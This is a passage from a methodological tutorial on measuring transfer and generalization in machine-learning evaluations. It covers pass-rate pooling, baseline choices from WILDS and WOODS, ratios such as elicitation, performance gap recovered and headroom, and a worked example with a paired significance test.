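| Count them as failures | 220 of 400 | 55% |

Pooling gives each easy task twice the weight of a hard one. Averaging within tasks weights them equally but still leaves out the crashes. A crash should count as a failure if the agent caused it, for example by filling up the disk. If the testing server went down, the team should repeat the attempt.

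*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* pools attempts and counts only those that the grading program scored. It doesn't print the number of attempts, but readers can tell from the percentages that a few are missing. DeepSeek's model made two attempts at each of 89 changed coding tasks, or 178 attempts, and passed 62.5%. No whole number out of 178 rounds to 62.5%, but 110 out of 176 is exactly 62.5%. Two missing attempts hardly matter here, but if the paper had printed the counts, readers wouldn't have to work them out.

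The same comparison used four attempts at each original task. The unequal numbers of attempts don't bias an average pass rate, but they make the rate on the changed tasks less precise. They would bias a score that counts a task as solved if any attempt passes.

### Rates over items solved on the source

Some evaluations pair each source item with a target version and report the target success rate only for pairs whose source item the model solved. Training on the source task changes the number of these pairs, and so changes the denominator. Suppose that before training a model solves 20 of 100 source problems and the target versions of 16 of those 20, a rate of 80%. After training, it solves 80 source problems and the target versions of 56 of those 80, a rate of 70%. The rate falls even though the number of target versions solved in these pairs more than triples.

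Chance alone can also make such a rate look like a failure to transfer. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each problem on each attempt and takes the same test twice, then on the second run it will solve only about 60% of the problems it solved on the first. Someone who treated the second run as a new target would report a loss of about 40%. Reporting the full two-by-two count (both solved, only the source, only the target, neither) avoids this problem.

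### The drop from source to target

A common summary of the two results is source accuracy minus target accuracy. In the invented example, this drop was 5 points before tuning (60% − 55%) and 20 points afterwards (90% − 70%). The drop quadrupled even though target accuracy rose by 15 points, so it can't be used to measure transfer. Effective robustness accounts for source accuracy, but it requires many baseline models.

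The drop also depends on how hard the target is. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to find heads of wheat in photographs, with source images from Europe and target images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, even a model trained on images of them would score lower there than a model trained on European images scores in Europe.

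Koh and colleagues therefore recommend changing the training data while testing on the same target items. They describe five comparisons that supply the reference score.

| Comparison | How to get the reference score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train on target data, test on the target | Needs about as much labelled target data as source data |
| Mixed-to-test | Train on source and target data, test on the target | The model has to fit both, so the reference may be too low |
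| Train-to-train | Train on source data, test on held-out source items | The target may be harder |
| Average | Take the average over all groups, to compare with the worst group | The worst group may be harder |
| Random split | Mix all the data and split them at random | The test items differ from the target items |

None of the ten datasets had enough target data for a test-to-test comparison. Four used a mixed-to-test comparison, including the wheat images, where the score was 63.3% when training included some target images and 49.6% when it did not. Koh and colleagues accepted a train-to-train comparison for the wildlife photographs because they had split hundreds of cameras at random between source and target, so neither set should be much harder than the other.

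Gagnon-Audet and colleagues used mixed-to-test for most of their WOODS datasets. In their sleep recordings, a model trained on data from four machines scored 40.1% on data from a fifth, machine C. A model trained on all five scored 63.4% on machine C, so the gap on the target is 23 points. That second model averaged 78.1% on the other four machines, and using this figure instead would give a gap of 38 points. The extra 15 points reflect harder recordings, perhaps because the people recorded on machine C were much older, at 73 on average.

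When the source has a shortcut, the reference score may be higher than any model could reach by doing the task. In the team's artificial signals, a model that follows the slow wave, the shortcut, scores 85% on the source and 10% on the target, a gap of 75 points. A model that follows the fast wave can score at most 75% on the target, so only 65 points of that gap can be closed.

Mixed-to-test gives a smaller gap than training on target data alone. Over all three groups of data together, the slow wave is right only 60% of the time, so training favours the fast wave. Scores were 74.5% with target data in training and 9.8% without, a gap of 64.7 points. A model trained on target data alone could learn to reverse the slow wave and score 90%, which would overstate the gap.

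Mixing the data doesn't always prevent this. In one of the WOODS video datasets, the shortcut is the colour of handwritten digits, and a model can reach 75% accuracy using the digits alone. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first labelled frame, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, which is the target. A model trained on all three frames scored about 90% on the third, presumably because it learned that colour usually indicates the opposite label there. A model using only the digits therefore couldn't close the paper's full 79.3-point gap for this dataset.

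### Ways to scale a gain

Measures of transfer usually start from target scores alone. Let Z be a model's target accuracy before source training, S its target accuracy afterwards, and T the ceiling accuracy from training on the target. The transfer effect is S − Z. Researchers often divide this effect by another quantity to compare targets, and the choice of divisor can change which target looks best, as in these invented results.

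| Target | Z | S | T | S − Z | S/T | (S − Z)/T | (S − Z)/(T − Z) | (S − Z)/(1 − Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 70% | 10 pp | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 85% | 90% | 98% | 5 pp | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| C | 10% | 14% | 16% | 4 pp | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Target A has the largest gain in points. B comes first by S/T and by the share of errors removed (the last column), and C comes first by the other two ratios.

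#### Elicitation

Clymer and colleagues call the ratio S/T "elicitation". They want it to measure the share of items within a model's capability that the model solves after source training. Their reward model tuned on Python and tested on US history has an accuracy of 84% and an elicitation of 87%.

S/T is high whenever the untrained model was already good, as with target B. The ratio also has no correction for chance, so guessing between two responses gives about 0.5 if the ceiling is close to 100%. S/T is a share of solvable items only if the target-trained model solves everything that the source-trained one does, but each may solve items that the other misses.

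Differential elicitation, (S − Z)/T, excludes what the model could already do. But its highest possible value is (T − Z)/T, which depends on the target. On the 15 shifts in Clymer and colleagues' final benchmark, this maximum averages 48%. Their best method scored 12%, a quarter of that maximum, and ordinary tuning scored 4%. Clymer and colleagues print the 48% beside every score, which is good practice.

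Both ratios depend on a good estimate of T. Target data may teach the model a new skill, which makes T too high as a measure of what the model could already do. Clymer and colleagues found signs of this on some simple algorithmic tasks. With too little target data, T may be too low, and S/T can exceed 1.

#### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides the gain over the baseline by the distance between the baseline and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three models it requires: a small one tuned on correct labels, a large one tuned on the small one's labels, and a large one tuned on correct labels. Their accuracies are, in order, the weak score (the baseline), the weak-to-strong score and the ceiling.

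PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

On standard language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. On the data for ChatGPT's reward model, they usually recovered only about 10%. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the students got larger.

PGR can fall even when larger students are more accurate, because their ceilings are also higher. Suppose the weak score is 50%. A student that reaches 60% with a ceiling of 70% recovers half of the gap, while a larger student that reaches 64% with a ceiling of 90% recovers only 35%.

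PGR is hard to compare across supervisors for a similar reason. If a student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 50% with a supervisor that scores 60% and 75% with one that scores 40%. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found the differences in PGR between its weak models uninformative and used accuracy in its main text.

PGR is also unstable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one ceiling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was only 7.4% accuracy. The gap between baseline and ceiling was therefore at most 7.4 points, so one extra point of accuracy changes PGR by at least 13 points. The paper calls PGR invalid when the weak model scores above the ceiling, and omits it for two of four benchmarks in one comparison.

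Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used performance gap recovered (PGR) to score AI agents that look for better weak-to-strong methods. PGR is negative when a student does worse than its teacher, although Anthropic describes the scale as running from 0 to 1. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. Replacing negative values with zero would hide these results and inflate the average.

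For a claim of transfer, the no-source baseline replaces the weak score. A team can also use a stricter baseline, such as the shuffled-label control. For a similar reason, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, add a second ratio to PGR. This ratio compares the student with the same large model tuned directly on the few correct labels that the small model had. If direct tuning works better, the small model's labels have no practical benefit, even if PGR is high.

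Ratios with small denominators can also mislead in other settings. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) studies how much scores vary between runs. Dividing this variation by the mean score enlarged it roughly a hundred times more for scores below 5% than for mid-range scores. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) compares the evidence for a trading strategy on the data used to develop it with the evidence on later data. Its main measure is the difference between the two, because the ratio becomes undefined as the later evidence approaches zero, when a warning would be most useful.

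#### Headroom

Dividing the gain by 1 − Z gives the share of the remaining errors that training removed. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) uses this measure because a task with a lower starting score tends to gain more points from the same amount of training. The paper tests whether self-training helps most on the kind of problem where the model is weakest. It compares that kind with an easy kind and with another that started almost as low. The paper could attribute the effect to weakness rather than to a low start only if training removed a larger share of the remaining errors on the weakest kind than on either of the others.

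The measure assumes that a perfect score is attainable. On the artificial signals from WOODS, a model that doesn't use the shortcut can reach at most 75%, so going from 10% to that limit closes only 72% of the headroom. When the starting score is already high, a few items can change the measure a lot. Going from 96 to 98 correct out of 100 closes half of the headroom, as much as going from 50 to 75.

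Zhang and colleagues divide gains by headroom in their programming benchmark, but they also report the raw gains and scores. Their untrained model starts from a similar score at every distance, so the division hardly changes the comparison.

Anyone can calculate all of these ratios from Z, S and T, so a report should always give the three scores with their counts and treat any ratio as a supplement.

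### The invented example, completed

Suppose the invented team's search finds 10 of its 100 science questions in the mathematics source data, rather than the 20 we supposed earlier. The team tests four versions of the model on the other 90 questions. It trains the last version on separate science questions.

| Version | Correct out of 90 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 48 | 53.3% |
| Tuned on mathematics with shuffled labels | 56 | 62.2% |
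| Tuned on mathematics with correct labels | 62 | 68.9% |
| Trained on the target | 72 | 80.0% |

The model answered 7 of the ten leaked questions correctly before tuning and 8 after, which are included in the original totals of 55 and 70. Its accuracy after tuning is 70/100 = 70% with full credit for the leaked questions, 62/90 = 68.9% without them, and 62/100 = 62% if they all count as wrong. The last figure is lower only because it counts eight correct answers as wrong. On the 90 clean questions, the model gained 14 correct answers, or 15.6 points.

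With Z = 48, S = 62 and T = 72 questions, the ratios are as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 62/72 | 0.86 |
| Differential elicitation | (62 − 48)/72 | 0.19 |
| Gap recovered, from the untrained model | (62 − 48)/(72 − 48) = 14/24 | 58% |
| Gap recovered, from the shuffled-label control | (62 − 56)/(72 − 56) = 6/16 | 38% |
| Headroom closed | (62 − 48)/(90 − 48) = 14/42 | 33% |

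The untrained model's elicitation was already 48/72 = 0.67, so the trained model's 0.86 makes transfer look more complete than it is. Of the 14 questions gained, the control accounts for 8, so at most 6 depend on correct labels. Those 6 are 25% of the original 24-question gap. The 38% is higher because it divides the same 6 by the 16-question gap that remains after the control's gain.

#### How certain is the difference?

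The two tuned models answered the same 90 questions, so the team should compare them question by question. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't help show which is better. Suppose the model tuned on correct labels got 10 questions right that the control missed, and missed 4 that the control got right.

If correct labels made no difference, each of these 14 questions would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 10 or more wins out of 14 is

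(1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 16,384 = 0.09

where the terms on top count the ways to get 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 wins, and 16,384 is 2¹⁴. Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.18. A difference this large would be fairly common even if the labels didn't matter.

The totals of 62 and 56 aren't enough for this calculation. The p-value would be 0.03 with 6 questions won and none lost, but about 0.39 with 20 won and 14 lost.

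An interval shows the uncertainty more directly. With b questions won, c lost and n in total, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For b = 10, c = 4 and n = 90, the standard error is 4.1 points, so the 95% interval for the 6.7-point difference runs from about −1 to 15 points. Even if the 16-question gap were known exactly, dividing the ends of this interval by it would give a range of −8% to 83% around the estimate of 38% recovered. At the same rates of winning and losing, the team would need about 270 clean questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

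The evidence that tuning raised the score at all is stronger. If the 14-question gain over the untrained model came from 20 questions won and 6 lost, p is 0.009 and the interval runs from about 5 to 26 points.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of questions. Another training run on the same data could produce a different model. On the tumour images in WILDS, target accuracy averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. If the invented team's runs vary that much, one run of each kind can't show much about the effect of correct labels, however many questions the team adds. It should repeat both kinds of run and report every result.

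#### A results table and its wording

The team's results table lists each test in its own row with its own number of items. One row is for the earlier test with options of equal length, which used all 100 questions.

| Test | Items | Before tuning | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: mathematics | 400 | 240 (60.0%) | not run | 360 (90.0%) | not run |
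| Target: clean science questions | 90 | 48 (53.3%) | 56 (62.2%) | 62 (68.9%) | 72 (80.0%) |
| Target: leaked science questions | 10 | 7 | not run | 8 | not run |
| Target: options of equal length, leaked questions included | 100 | 51 (51.0%) | not run | 57 (57.0%) | not run |

The last row matters for the comparison with the control. The model could have learned to choose long options from the correct labels but not from the shuffled ones, so this shortcut could explain part or all of the six-question difference.

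The team could describe its results like this:

> Tuning on mathematics raised accuracy on 90 clean science questions from 53.3% to 68.9% (20 newly correct, 6 newly wrong, p = 0.009). The same tuning with shuffled labels reached 62.2%. The model tuned with correct labels answered six more questions correctly than this control (it alone was right on 10, the control alone on 4, p = 0.18), but this difference is too uncertain to attribute to the labels. When all the answer options were the same length, tuning raised the score from 51 to 57 out of 100 questions, including ten leaked ones. We trained each version once. Accuracy rose on this science test, but these results do not establish that mathematical reasoning caused the gain.
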